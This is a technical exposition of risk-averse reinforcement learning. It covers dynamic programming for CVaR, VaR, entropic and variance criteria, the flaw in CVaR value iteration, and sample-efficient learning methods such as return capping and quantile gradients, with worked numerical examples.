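An agent that maximises expected return can use the Bellman equation, which needs one number for each state. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR needs far more numbers, because it adds a running total to the state and repeats the calculation for every threshold. Researchers have therefore looked for equations for risk measures that are as simple as the Bellman equation. A few measures have one, but an equation for CVaR that many papers relied on turned out in 2023 to be wrong.

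Suppose throughout that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so that the only difficulty is computation.

### Why the one-step equation breaks

The Bellman equation depends on the tower property, the rule that E[R] = E[ E[R | Y] ]. To see what goes wrong without it, suppose ice causes all the crashes on the short route. One day in ten is icy, and half the runs on icy days end in a crash. The overall crash rate is still 5%.

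The mean return can be calculated in two stages, first for each kind of day and then across days. It is −20 on an icy day and 10 on a dry one, so the overall mean is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7, as before. The same method gives the wrong answer for CVaR at 10%. CVaR is −50 on an icy day, because the worst tenth of icy runs all crash, and 10 on a dry day. The worst tenth of days are the icy ones, so the two-stage result is −50, whereas the CVaR of the return as a whole is still −20. The two-stage calculation takes the worst tenth of runs within the worst tenth of days, which is only the worst 1% of runs.

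The static CVaR, −20, applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. The nested CVaR, −50, applies it again at every step, to the value of what follows. Hau and colleagues note that most static risk measures lack the tower property, so their static and nested values can differ.

Without the property, one number per state may not be enough to summarise the future, and the best action may depend on what happened earlier. A plan that was best at the start may also look wrong later. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent with a variance penalty may deliberately seek losses after an unexpectedly large reward. Suppose the agent receives 0 or 20 with equal probability and can then throw some of it away. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 times the variance, keeping everything scores 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. The best plan is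 to throw away 10 if the reward is 20, which leaves returns of 0 and 10 and scores 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. But once the agent has received the 20, no uncertainty remains, and throwing away 10 only reduces its return.

An agent that optimises static CVaR can stop being risk-averse partway through a task. Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, mention a portfolio problem in which a static measure makes a risk-averse investor act as if risk-neutral at intermediate stages. This can happen with the running-total method because it penalises the shortfall below a threshold z. Once every possible return is below z, each extra unit of return reduces the shortfall by one unit, so the agent maximises the mean from then on. For example, a vehicle that has crashed in the morning may take the short route all afternoon, which is optimal under static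 CVaR but not what most operators would want.

### Nested measures and their price

Time consistency rules out such changes of mind. It concerns two plans that give the same rewards up to some step. If the first is at least as good as the second from that step onwards, whatever has happened by then, it should also be at least as good from the start.

Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that only nested measures have this property, under three mild conditions. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate the result. A run with no rewards must have the value 0, better rewards must never lower the value, and a reward that the agent already knows must simply add to it. Any time-consistent measure then has the form

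r₀ + ρ₀( r₁ + ρ₁( r₂ + ρ₂( r₃ + … ) ) ),

where each ρ is a risk measure that looks one step ahead. It could be CVaR, the entropic measure or the mean minus a one-sided deviation. With the same ρ at every step, and with discounting, the Bellman equation keeps its shape and ρ takes the place of the mean:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ ρ( V(s′) ) ].

The equation works because ρ never falls when the value of a next state rises. The agent can therefore choose the best action in each state separately, since an improvement in one state cannot make an earlier state worse. Solving a problem backwards like this, one step at a time, is called dynamic programming.

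According to Delage, static measures are easy to interpret but can violate consistency, whereas nested measures are consistent and have Bellman equations but can be hard to interpret. For example, the CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR is not the mean of the worst 10% of runs, or of any other fixed fraction.

Nested CVaR can also be far too cautious. Suppose a van makes 100 independent deliveries in a run, each earning 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The van still completes an average of about 84.5 deliveries in the worst tenth of runs, and this average is its static CVaR at 10%. The worst tenth of outcomes for any single delivery is a failure, so the nested CVaR is 0, as if every delivery failed. An agent that maximised nested CVaR would exchange the whole run for a sure return of 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) calls nested risk "very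 conservative" because it lets the worst happen at every step.

A milder level at each step would help, but the right level depends on the length of the run. To match the static figure, the one-step level has to be about 0.35 for ten deliveries and about 0.65 for 100. So an operator cannot choose the level just from knowing what fraction of runs matters.

Nested CVaR can even be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose that the vehicle stays at home on icy days, for a return of 0, and that on dry days it crashes with probability 0.01, for a return of −50, and otherwise gets 10. CVaR at 10% is 4 on a dry day, which is better than 0, so the worst tenth of days are the icy ones. The nested CVaR is therefore 0, which leaves out the crashes, although they make up 0.9% of all runs. Static CVaR includes them and is −4.5.

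Yu and Shen use another consistent measure, which applies a mixture of the mean and CVaR to each step's reward, then averages over the states the agent might be in. Each threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula becomes an extra action the agent chooses one step ahead, so ordinary algorithms for expected return can solve the problem. With all the weight on CVaR at 10%, the icy road scores 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 10 = 4, much milder than the static figure of −20, because the measure averages over the weather instead of concentrating on the worst days.

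An operator who wants to make a promise about whole runs, such as "the worst 5% will average at least 0", needs a static measure. A nested measure makes more sense for an agent that has to justify each decision from its present situation.

### Entropic risk with and without discounting

Without discounting, the entropic measure doesn't force this choice, because its static and nested versions are the same. By definition,

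exp(−β Ent_β(R | Y)) = E[ exp(−βR) | Y ].

Averaging both sides over Y turns the right-hand side into E[exp(−βR)], so Ent_β(R) = Ent_β( Ent_β(R | Y) ). In the icy road example with β = 0.01, the entropic risk is −24.4 on icy days and 10 on dry ones. Applying the measure again to these two values gives 5.97, which is the entropic risk of the short route as a whole.

Howard and Matheson derived the Bellman equation for the entropic risk measure in 1972. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that, as a consequence, some policy is optimal for every subproblem, so an agent following it never has reason to abandon it. Under other risk measures, a policy that is best from the start can be suboptimal at intermediate steps.

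Discounting spoils this, because the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. Multiplying a return by γ changes the effective level of risk aversion:

Ent_β(γX) = γ Ent_βγ(X).

Each step into the future brings another factor of γ. To maximise the static measure of the discounted return, the agent must therefore use the level βγᵗ at step t:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Ent_βγᵗ⁺¹( V_t+1(s′) ) ].

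Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) developed this approach for both entropic risk and EVaR in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. EVaR is the highest value of Ent_β(R) + (log α)/β over all β, so an agent can solve the entropic problem for a range of β and keep the best result. Because βγᵗ approaches zero as t grows, the agent can also switch to the risk-neutral policy after enough steps with little loss.

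Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) found in *RASR* that the best policy now depends on the time, even in a task without an end. Suppose β is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the vehicle reaches the fork between the short and long routes at step t. The long route scores higher while βγᵗ is above about 0.0098, so the agent takes the long route if it reaches the fork by step 22 and the short route from step 23. It switches because a crash at step 23 reduces the discounted return by only about 4, and an agent with entropic risk is nearly risk-neutral about small stakes. If the agent always reset t to 0 on reaching the fork, it would take the long route.

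Keeping β fixed removes the dependence on time. The value then solves

U(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Ent_β( U(s′) ) ],

which is a nested criterion and no longer the entropic risk of the discounted return. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove that each round of calculation shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, as it does for expected return. The reason is simple. If two guesses at U differ by at most d in every state, their entropic risks also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated calculation converges to it from any starting guess. (The same argument covers nested CVaR, since it uses only monotonicity and translation invariance.)

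Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the gap between the nested and static values shrinks at least in proportion to β as β approaches zero. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) use the fixed-β criterion, for which some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

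At the fork, an agent with a fixed β of 0.1 always takes the long route. That seems preferable if the discount factor is mainly a mathematical convenience, because a crash in an hour then matters as much as a crash now. If later losses matter less, the shrinking level is correct.

### Which measures allow exact dynamic programming?

It would be natural to hope that an agent could handle other measures by storing more information. Instead of one number per state, it could store the full distribution of future returns and choose the action whose distribution scores best. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this does not help. Without discounting, the only measures that this procedure always optimises are the mean and the entropic measures, among measures that change continuously with the return distribution. (Measures that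 rank distributions in the same order count as one.)

The proof uses two requirements. The first is the independence premise, which requires that mixing two options with the same third one not reverse their order, because the agent chooses its action in one state without considering what would have happened in others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that any continuous measure that meets this premise ranks distributions by the mean of some utility u. The second is that adding the same amount c to both options must not reverse their order, because the agent ignores rewards it has already collected. Two utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Raising the return by c therefore multiplies the slope of u by the same factor at every return, and only linear and exponential functions have this property.

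The earlier examples each fail one of the requirements. CVaR fails independence, since a coin toss reversed its ranking. The vehicle whose losses counted double satisfied independence, but its choice of route changed with its earnings. VaR falls outside the theorem because it can jump when a probability changes slightly, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles also fail independence. The worst case can jump too, but it has a one-step equation that replaces the mean with the lowest value among the possible next states.

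Therefore, even if an algorithm estimates the whole return distribution and picks the action with the best CVaR of future return in every state, it may not achieve the best static CVaR for the run.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Dynamic programming can compute the variance and other moments of a fixed policy's return exactly. For CVaR, the agent can store N quantiles of the future return in each state, which introduces some error. Marthe and colleagues prove that this error is at most H²Δ/(2Nα), where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of a single reward. In their test on a chain of 70 steps, the error grew with the square of the number of steps.

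An agent can escape the theorem by adding something to the state. The running total is one option. For CVaR, another seemed more attractive.

### CVaR value iteration

Pflug and Pichler had found a correct way to calculate the static CVaR of a fixed policy one step at a time. The worst fraction α of runs pass through various next states. Let w(s′) be the share of these bad runs that pass through s′. Then

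CVaR_α(R) = min over w of Σ w(s′) CVaR_y(s′)(R | s′), where y(s′) = α w(s′) / P(s′).

The shares add up to 1, and no level y(s′) may exceed 1. The division that gives the minimum collects the worst runs overall. On the icy road with α = 0.1, all the bad runs come from icy days, so w is 1 for ice and the level for ice is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. On an icy day the agent should therefore use the mean of all runs, −20, which is the correct static CVaR. Nested CVaR keeps the level at 0.1 and gets −50.

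Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a method for finding the best policy. They added the current level y to the state and chose the best action at each step:

V(s, y) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over w of Σ w(s′) V(s′, y(s′)) ],

where y(s′) is now y w(s′) / P(s′ | s, a). The level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any number, so a modest grid of levels seemed sufficient. The equation has the same error-shrinking property as the ordinary Bellman equation. Chow and colleagues gave theorems stating that its solution was the optimal CVaR, and they used it to plan paths on a grid with thousands of states. They also said that a single calculation gave the best policy for every level at once. Many later papers built on the method.

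In 2023, Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality theorems with a problem involving a single decision. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. It receives 10 in B, while in A it chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximise CVaR at α = 0.5.

The correct answer takes two lines. With the safe action, half of the runs return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, 20% of runs return −50, 50% return 10 and 30% return 100, so the CVaR is

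(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The safe action is better, and randomising between the two does not help, so the true optimum is 0.

To apply Chow and colleagues' method, let w be the share of the bad runs that start in A. Since α and the probability of A are both 0.5, the level in A also equals w. The safe action contributes nothing in A, so its score is 10(1 − w). For the risky action, the bad runs in A are all losses of 50 until w reaches 0.4, after which they include gains of 100. The risky action's score is therefore 10 − 60w up to w = 0.4 and 90w − 50 above that.

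| Share w from state A | Safe action | Risky action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all w | 0 | −14 | 4 |

The correct calculation finds the lowest value for each action and then picks the better action, which gives the higher of 0 and −14. The algorithm picks the better action for each w and then finds the lowest value, which gives 4. In symbols, it replaces

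max over policies of min over w

with

min over w of max over policies.

The replacement can only raise the result, because it allows the action to change with w. In the correct order, the agent commits to an action, which then determines the worst runs, but the swapped order lets the agent see which runs count as the worst before it acts. The resulting value of 4 is not the CVaR of any actual policy.

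The wrong value can also lead to the wrong action. At w = 0.6 both actions have a CVaR of 0 in state A, so the algorithm could choose either one. If it doesn't choose the safe one, the agent ends up with −14. A finer grid of levels doesn't help, because rounding doesn't cause the error.

Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the mistake because the formula is correct for any fixed policy. They list several papers whose claims of optimality fail because of the mistake, and note that it also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar published formula for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

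### Why VaR escapes

An equation of this type does work for VaR. The best way to see why is to think of α as an allowance of misses. A policy achieves a VaR of at least t if no more than a fraction α of its runs return less than t. The agent can divide this allowance among the next states, giving each a level y(s′), as long as the average level Σ P(s′) y(s′) does not exceed α. The return it can then guarantee is the lowest of the VaRs in the separate states:

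VaR_α(R) = max over y of min over s′ of VaR_y(s′)(R | s′).

VaR takes the maximum over ways of dividing the allowance, whereas CVaR takes the minimum. Choosing a policy also means taking a maximum, and two maximums can be taken in either order. For any given division, each state can therefore use the action with the highest VaR at the level assigned to that state.

In the problem with states A and B, suppose α = 0.2. Levels of 0.4 for state A and 0 for state B average to 0.2. At level 0.4, the risky action in A has a VaR of 100, and B always returns 10, so the result is 10. This is correct, because the risky policy returns at least 10 on 80% of its runs. VaR doesn't account for the loss of 50 on the other 20%.

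The details depend on which quantile VaR refers to. Hau and colleagues use the highest return that qualifies as the quantile. If VaR is instead defined as the lowest, they show that the average level must stay strictly below α. An earlier version of the method got this condition wrong.

### No single policy for every level

The refutation left open whether a better algorithm could make Chow and colleagues' idea work. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that part of the idea cannot be made to work.

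They first explain the errors. For any policy that chooses its actions from the state and the current level, the algorithm's value is at least as high as the policy's true CVaR. It is too high when the levels the policy uses are inconsistent with the levels its behaviour implies. In state A, for example, no level is consistent with the algorithm's rule, which is to act safely at levels below 0.6 and take the risk above. If the agent acts safely, A is the worse state, so all the bad runs come from A and the level there should be 1, where the rule requires the risky action. If the agent takes the risk, 40% of the runs in A are among the bad ones, so the level should be 0.4, where the rule requires the safe action.

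Godbout and Durand then prove that in some problems no deterministic rule of this kind is best for every starting level, so no algorithm can find one. Their example adds a third action in state A. Agents that start with levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach A at level 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

The two-action problem contains such a conflict, because two agents can be in state A at the same level and need different actions. An agent that starts with α = 0.3 should take the safe action. All its bad runs then come from A, so its level there is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. An agent that starts with α = 0.8 should take the risky action, which gives a CVaR of 6.25 compared with 3.75. Its bad runs include 60% of the runs that start in A, so its level there is also 0.6.

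The method was appealing in large part because it was supposed to produce one policy for all levels. Godbout and Durand instead recommend training a separate policy for each level that matters, as the running-total methods do.

### How hard is a variance penalty?

Variance looks simpler than CVaR, but it also needs the running total. The variance of a return is its smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number m, so

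E[R] − λ Var(R) = max over m of E[ R − λ(R − m)² ].

For a fixed m, the agent maximises an ordinary utility of the total. It can then search over m, much as the CVaR method searches over thresholds. In both cases, the two maximums can be taken in either order.

The difficulty is the number of possible reward totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied whether there is a policy whose total reward has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. They proved that this question is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for answering it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses the puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 5 = 8.

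Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the puzzle into a decision problem. With probability 0.5, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to gain or lose each number. The variance can be zero only if these gains and losses add up to 0, which is possible only if the list can be split into two groups with the same sum. An agent that could always tell whether zero variance was achievable could therefore solve the puzzle.

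With 100 numbers there are about 10³⁰ combinations of gains and losses. But if none of the numbers is above 50, the running total can take at most 10,001 values, and an agent that tracks it can find the answer quickly. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms of this type. Their running time grows with the size of the rewards, not just the number of digits, so they are slow when rewards are large or finely graded. Discounting also slows any method that tracks a total, because discounted totals rarely coincide.

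Restricting the agent to simpler policies makes the problem harder. If its actions may depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. So although tracking the running total of rewards adds computation, letting actions depend on it can make the problem easier.

Randomising can also improve the result. Suppose one action always returns 0, another has a mean and variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed 0.5. An agent that must always choose the same action has to take the first, so its mean is 0. If it can instead choose the second with probability 0.29, it raises the mean to 0.29 and stays within the limit. A deterministic agent can get a similar benefit by basing its choice on some irrelevant earlier event, as if it had tossed a coin, so the best deterministic policy may depend on more of the history than the running total.

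### Methods and costs

The entries below give the computation needed to find the best policy when the model is known. "Static" means that the measure applies to the return of the whole run.

| Measure | Method | What the agent must calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Bellman equation | one number per state |
| Worst case | Bellman equation with the lowest next value in place of the mean | one number per state |
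| Nested CVaR or nested entropic risk | Bellman equation with a one-step risk measure | one number per state, but the result is hard to interpret |
| Static entropic risk | one-step equation with level βγᵗ | one number per state and step |
| Static EVaR | entropic problems for a range of β | one number per state and step, for every β |
| Static VaR | one-step equation with the level added to the state | one number per state, step and level |
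| Static CVaR | running total and a search over thresholds | one number per state, step and total, for every threshold |
| Mean minus variance | running total and a search over m | one number per state, step and total, for every m |

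## How do agents learn risk-averse policies from experience?

An agent without access to the transition probabilities has to learn from its own runs. If its objective gives the most weight to the worst 5% of them, most of its experience seems to be of little use. Much of the research on learning risk-averse policies addresses this problem.

### Learning from the worst runs

The most common approach is a policy gradient. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. For every action the agent took, an ordinary policy gradient moves θ along this direction by an amount that depends on the return.

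Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published a version for CVaR in 2015. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the returns R₁, …, R_N.
2. Find q, the α-quantile of these returns.
3. Discard every run with a return above q.
4. Make the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

In symbols, the estimated gradient is

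∇CVaR_α ≈ (1/(αN)) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where the first sum covers only the runs with Rᵢ ≤ q. The formula follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression z − E[(z − R)₊]/α. At the best threshold z, a small change in z makes no difference, so the agent can hold z fixed at q and differentiate the rest.

Suppose an untrained agent takes the short route on half of its runs, with N = 400 and α = 0.05. On average, ten runs end in a crash. The worst 20 runs are then the ten crashes and ten long-route runs, so q is 6. Each crash has a weight of −50 − 6 = −56, and the long-route runs have a weight of 0. The update makes the short route less likely, and repeated updates lead the agent to the long route.

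### Blindness to success

The method discards 95% of the runs when α is 0.05, so it needs about twenty times as many runs as an ordinary policy gradient to use the same number in each update.

A more serious problem appears if the operator lowers α to 0.01. The worst 1% of 400 runs is four runs, and with about ten crashes per batch, all four are usually crashes. The quantile q is then −50 and every weight is zero, so the policy does not change. Half of the runs take the long route and return 6, but the agent discards them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

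They demonstrated it in a task called the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. Crossing the zone therefore loses the agent only 6.4 points on average, so the short path has the highest expected return. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer path around the zone has the highest CVaR.

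The agent failed to learn the long path with the standard CVaR gradient. It took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5% used for learning. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that such a flat tail can trap an agent. Suppose that a fraction β of the policy's returns share the lowest value, where β is larger than α (this β is unrelated to the entropic risk measure). Over n updates of N runs each, the probability that the agent ever escapes is at most

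n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

The proof proceeds one update at a time. The gradient can be nonzero only if fewer than a fraction α of the runs in the batch have the lowest return, although the expected fraction is β. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a sample average is far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most exp(−2N(β − α)²). If the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same, and the same bound applies to the next update. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

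The bound is informative only if the flat tail is much wider than α. In the two-route example with α = 0.01, crashes make up 2.5% of the runs, and the bound is 0.84n, which rules nothing out. About one batch in a hundred contains fewer than four crashes. In those batches the quantile is 6, and the agent learns to avoid the short route after all.

### Starting mild and practising hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies, the first of which tightens the risk level gradually. Training starts with α = 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral learning, and α falls steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. Early updates therefore include successful runs.

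The second is to practise in difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur. In the maze, a separate sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges. After each batch, the sampler uses the cross-entropy method to shift these settings towards those of the worst runs. The agent corrects for the shift by reweighting the runs. For example, if the sampler raises the guard's frequency from 20% to 60%, each run with a guard counts for 0.2/0.6, or a third, and each run without one counts double. A fifth of the runs still use the original conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent improves.

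If the sampler could draw runs from exactly the worst fraction α, it would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its previous value, which would make up for the discarded runs. In practice the gain is smaller, because the sampler can only approximate sampling from that fraction.

The combined method learned the long path in the maze, but neither remedy worked alone. With only the hard conditions, the agent still failed to learn from its successes. It encountered the long path when trained with only the gradual schedule, but settled on the short one, which looks better while α is high. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy also encouraged the short path. The two remedies work together because the sampler makes the guard appear often enough for the short path to look bad even while α is still high.

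In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes included an emergency stop. With α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a greater distance than the risk-neutral agent and avoided the latter's rare accidents. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent, even on CVaR.

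The third task was to allocate servers to user requests, with occasional surges in demand. The combined method kept five servers running and added more during surges, while the standard CVaR gradient ran eight at all times. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four, which made its response times more sensitive to surges. The combined method had a better CVaR than the standard CVaR gradient and gave up less average performance.

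The main limitation is that someone must be able to control the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator. A company that trains a driving agent on real roads can choose the hour and the route, but not when another driver brakes.

### Using every run

Later methods try to learn from every run without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, observed that caution often matters in only a few states. On an empty road, for example, a cautious driver and a risk-neutral one behave alike. Their policy is a mixture,

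π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy and π′ is adjustable. The agent can train πⁿ on all its runs, and uses the CVaR gradient to learn π′ and the weight w(s). In a version of the maze, w(s) became large only near the start, where the safe path and the short path separate. The risk-neutral part also reaches the goal early in training, which removes the flat tail.

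Mixing works less well when the risk-neutral and cautious policies conflict. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested mixing on a simulated lunar lander that earned a bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The risk-neutral policy is to land on the right, and the cautious policy is to land on the left. The mixture ended up with the risk-neutral policy.

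Mead and colleagues' own method keeps every run but replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. The agent then maximises the mean of the capped returns. They prove that this gives the best CVaR if C is the VaR of the best policy. This is close to Bäuerle and Ott's method, because min(R, C) equals C − (C − R)₊, which is the constant C plus the reward their method gives for a threshold of C.

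On the two routes with α = 0.05, the correct cap is 6. The short route's mean capped return is then 0.95 × 6 − 2.5 = 3.2, compared with 6 for the long route. With a cap above about 8.95, the agent would choose the short route.

Since the agent does not know the correct cap, it estimates one from the VaR of its recent runs and adjusts it after each update. If the current policy is bad, this estimate could be so low that every capped return is the same. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. They also spread the capped return over the run, which helps the agent work out which actions mattered. Each step's reward is the change in the capped running total. If the uncapped total is 4, then 9, then 5, and the cap is 6, the rewards are 4, 2 and −1.

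They tested the method on a harder Guarded Maze, in which the step penalties continue for the whole episode. With return capping, the agent learned the long path in all six training runs. With a CVaR gradient built on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, it learned the long path in two of six runs, learned the short path in one, and never reached the goal in the other three. With the plain CVaR gradient, it never reached the goal. In a version of Bäuerle and Ott's casino game, the agent learned not to bet at all with the plain gradient, while return capping produced a policy with a higher CVaR.

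The minimum cap needs careful tuning. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked badly because the agent found the short path first and stopped exploring. A lower cap made the agent indifferent to path length early on, which gave it time to find the long path. For the lunar lander, the method needed a minimum cap based on the risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps of experience to learn.

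Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below α. Their objective is

(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (average VaR at levels from 0 to α).

Both parts have the same value for any policy, so the weight ω changes only how the agent estimates the gradient, not what it maximises. VaR has a one-step equation, so the agent can learn about it from every step of every run.

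To learn a risk-averse policy, the agent estimates the quantiles of the future return in each state. For the 10% quantile, it raises its estimate by 0.1 of a step when an outcome is above the estimate and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when an outcome is below. The estimate settles where 10% of outcomes lie below it. Training then reinforces actions whose results exceed the predicted quantile, including actions in good runs.

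Luo and Delage compared the methods by training each one ten times, with only 20 runs per update. In a maze with α = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient could therefore learn from only two runs per update, and it failed. Their own method quickly learned the safe path. Return capping reached high returns but did not always learn the safe path. This result may understate its ability, because Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes. On a lunar lander with a noisy reward for landing on the right, only the quantile method came close to always landing on the left, and it had the highest CVaR at α = 0.2.

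Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. They also restrict their search to policies that depend only on the current state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR share this restriction, although the best static policy may depend on the running total. Mead and colleagues include that total in the state.

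### Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning takes a different approach. Instead of estimating one mean for each state and action, the agent estimates the full distribution Z(s, a) of future returns. The distribution satisfies a version of the Bellman equation,

Z(s, a) = r + γ Z(s′, a′),

where the equality means that both sides have the same distribution. A neural network can represent each distribution by, say, 100 quantiles, and learn them with the quantile updates described above.

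Once the agent has the whole distribution, it can easily compute CVaR. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues proposed choosing in each state the action with the highest CVaR of future return, and several later methods did the same. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), for example, added optimism to the learned distribution so that the agent would explore more systematically and find a good policy sooner.

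Marthe and colleagues' theorem implies that this greedy rule does not always maximise static CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that it can also fail to maximise nested CVaR. Their counterexamples for the two measures are small enough to check by hand, and are given below with α = 0.1 and convenient numbers.

Suppose that a run returns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise reaches a fork. There, the agent can take a sure 1 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The gamble's CVaR at the fork is 0, so the greedy agent takes the sure 1. The worst 10% of its runs then all return 1, so its static CVaR is 1. If it had gambled, only 4% of all runs would have returned 0, and its static CVaR would have been (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 10)/0.1 = 6.

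Now suppose the agent must always gamble at the fork, but can decline the whole task at the start in return for a sure 1. The greedy agent compares 6 with 1 and accepts the task. A nested measure gives the fork a value of 0. Since 20% of runs lead to the fork, the worst tenth of first steps all lead there, so the whole task also has a nested value of 0. The best policy under the nested measure is therefore to take the sure 1. The greedy rule fails to maximise static CVaR in the previous problem and nested CVaR in this one.

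The rule can also make an agent too cautious late in a run. In one of Lim and Malik's tests, an agent makes three choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. At α = 0.7, the safer reward has the higher CVaR for a single choice, about 0.60 compared with 0.50. Over all three choices, with a discount factor of 0.9, choosing the riskier reward every time gives the higher CVaR, about 1.93 compared with 1.86, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A greedy agent considers only the rewards still to come, so it picks the safer reward on the last choice.

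Lim and Malik's solution is to keep a threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott do, and update it after every reward. In each state the agent chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the current threshold. They applied their method to deciding when to exercise stock options, training on data from 2005 to 2015 and testing on data from 2016 to 2019. Their method gave a better CVaR than the greedy rule, especially at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, the greedy rule had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR at α = 0.25 than a risk-neutral agent.

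The theory behind this solution covers only problems where a policy that depends on the current state alone can achieve the best static CVaR. Even for these problems, Lim and Malik prove only that the right answer is stable once the agent reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the lack of a convergence proof and adds that errors in the learned distribution distort the threshold. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends distributional learning to static spectral measures, which can weight bad returns in more varied ways.

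### Learning nested measures

A nested measure has a Bellman equation but is still difficult to learn from samples. The exact policy gradient for a coherent nested measure requires next states drawn from a distorted distribution in which bad outcomes are more common, and the environment produces only undistorted samples.

Luo and Delage (2026) avoid the distortion in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic. In their method, only the critic is risk-averse, and the actor shifts probability towards the actions with the highest estimated values. They prove that this converges to the best nested policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, given accurate values and a small enough learning rate.

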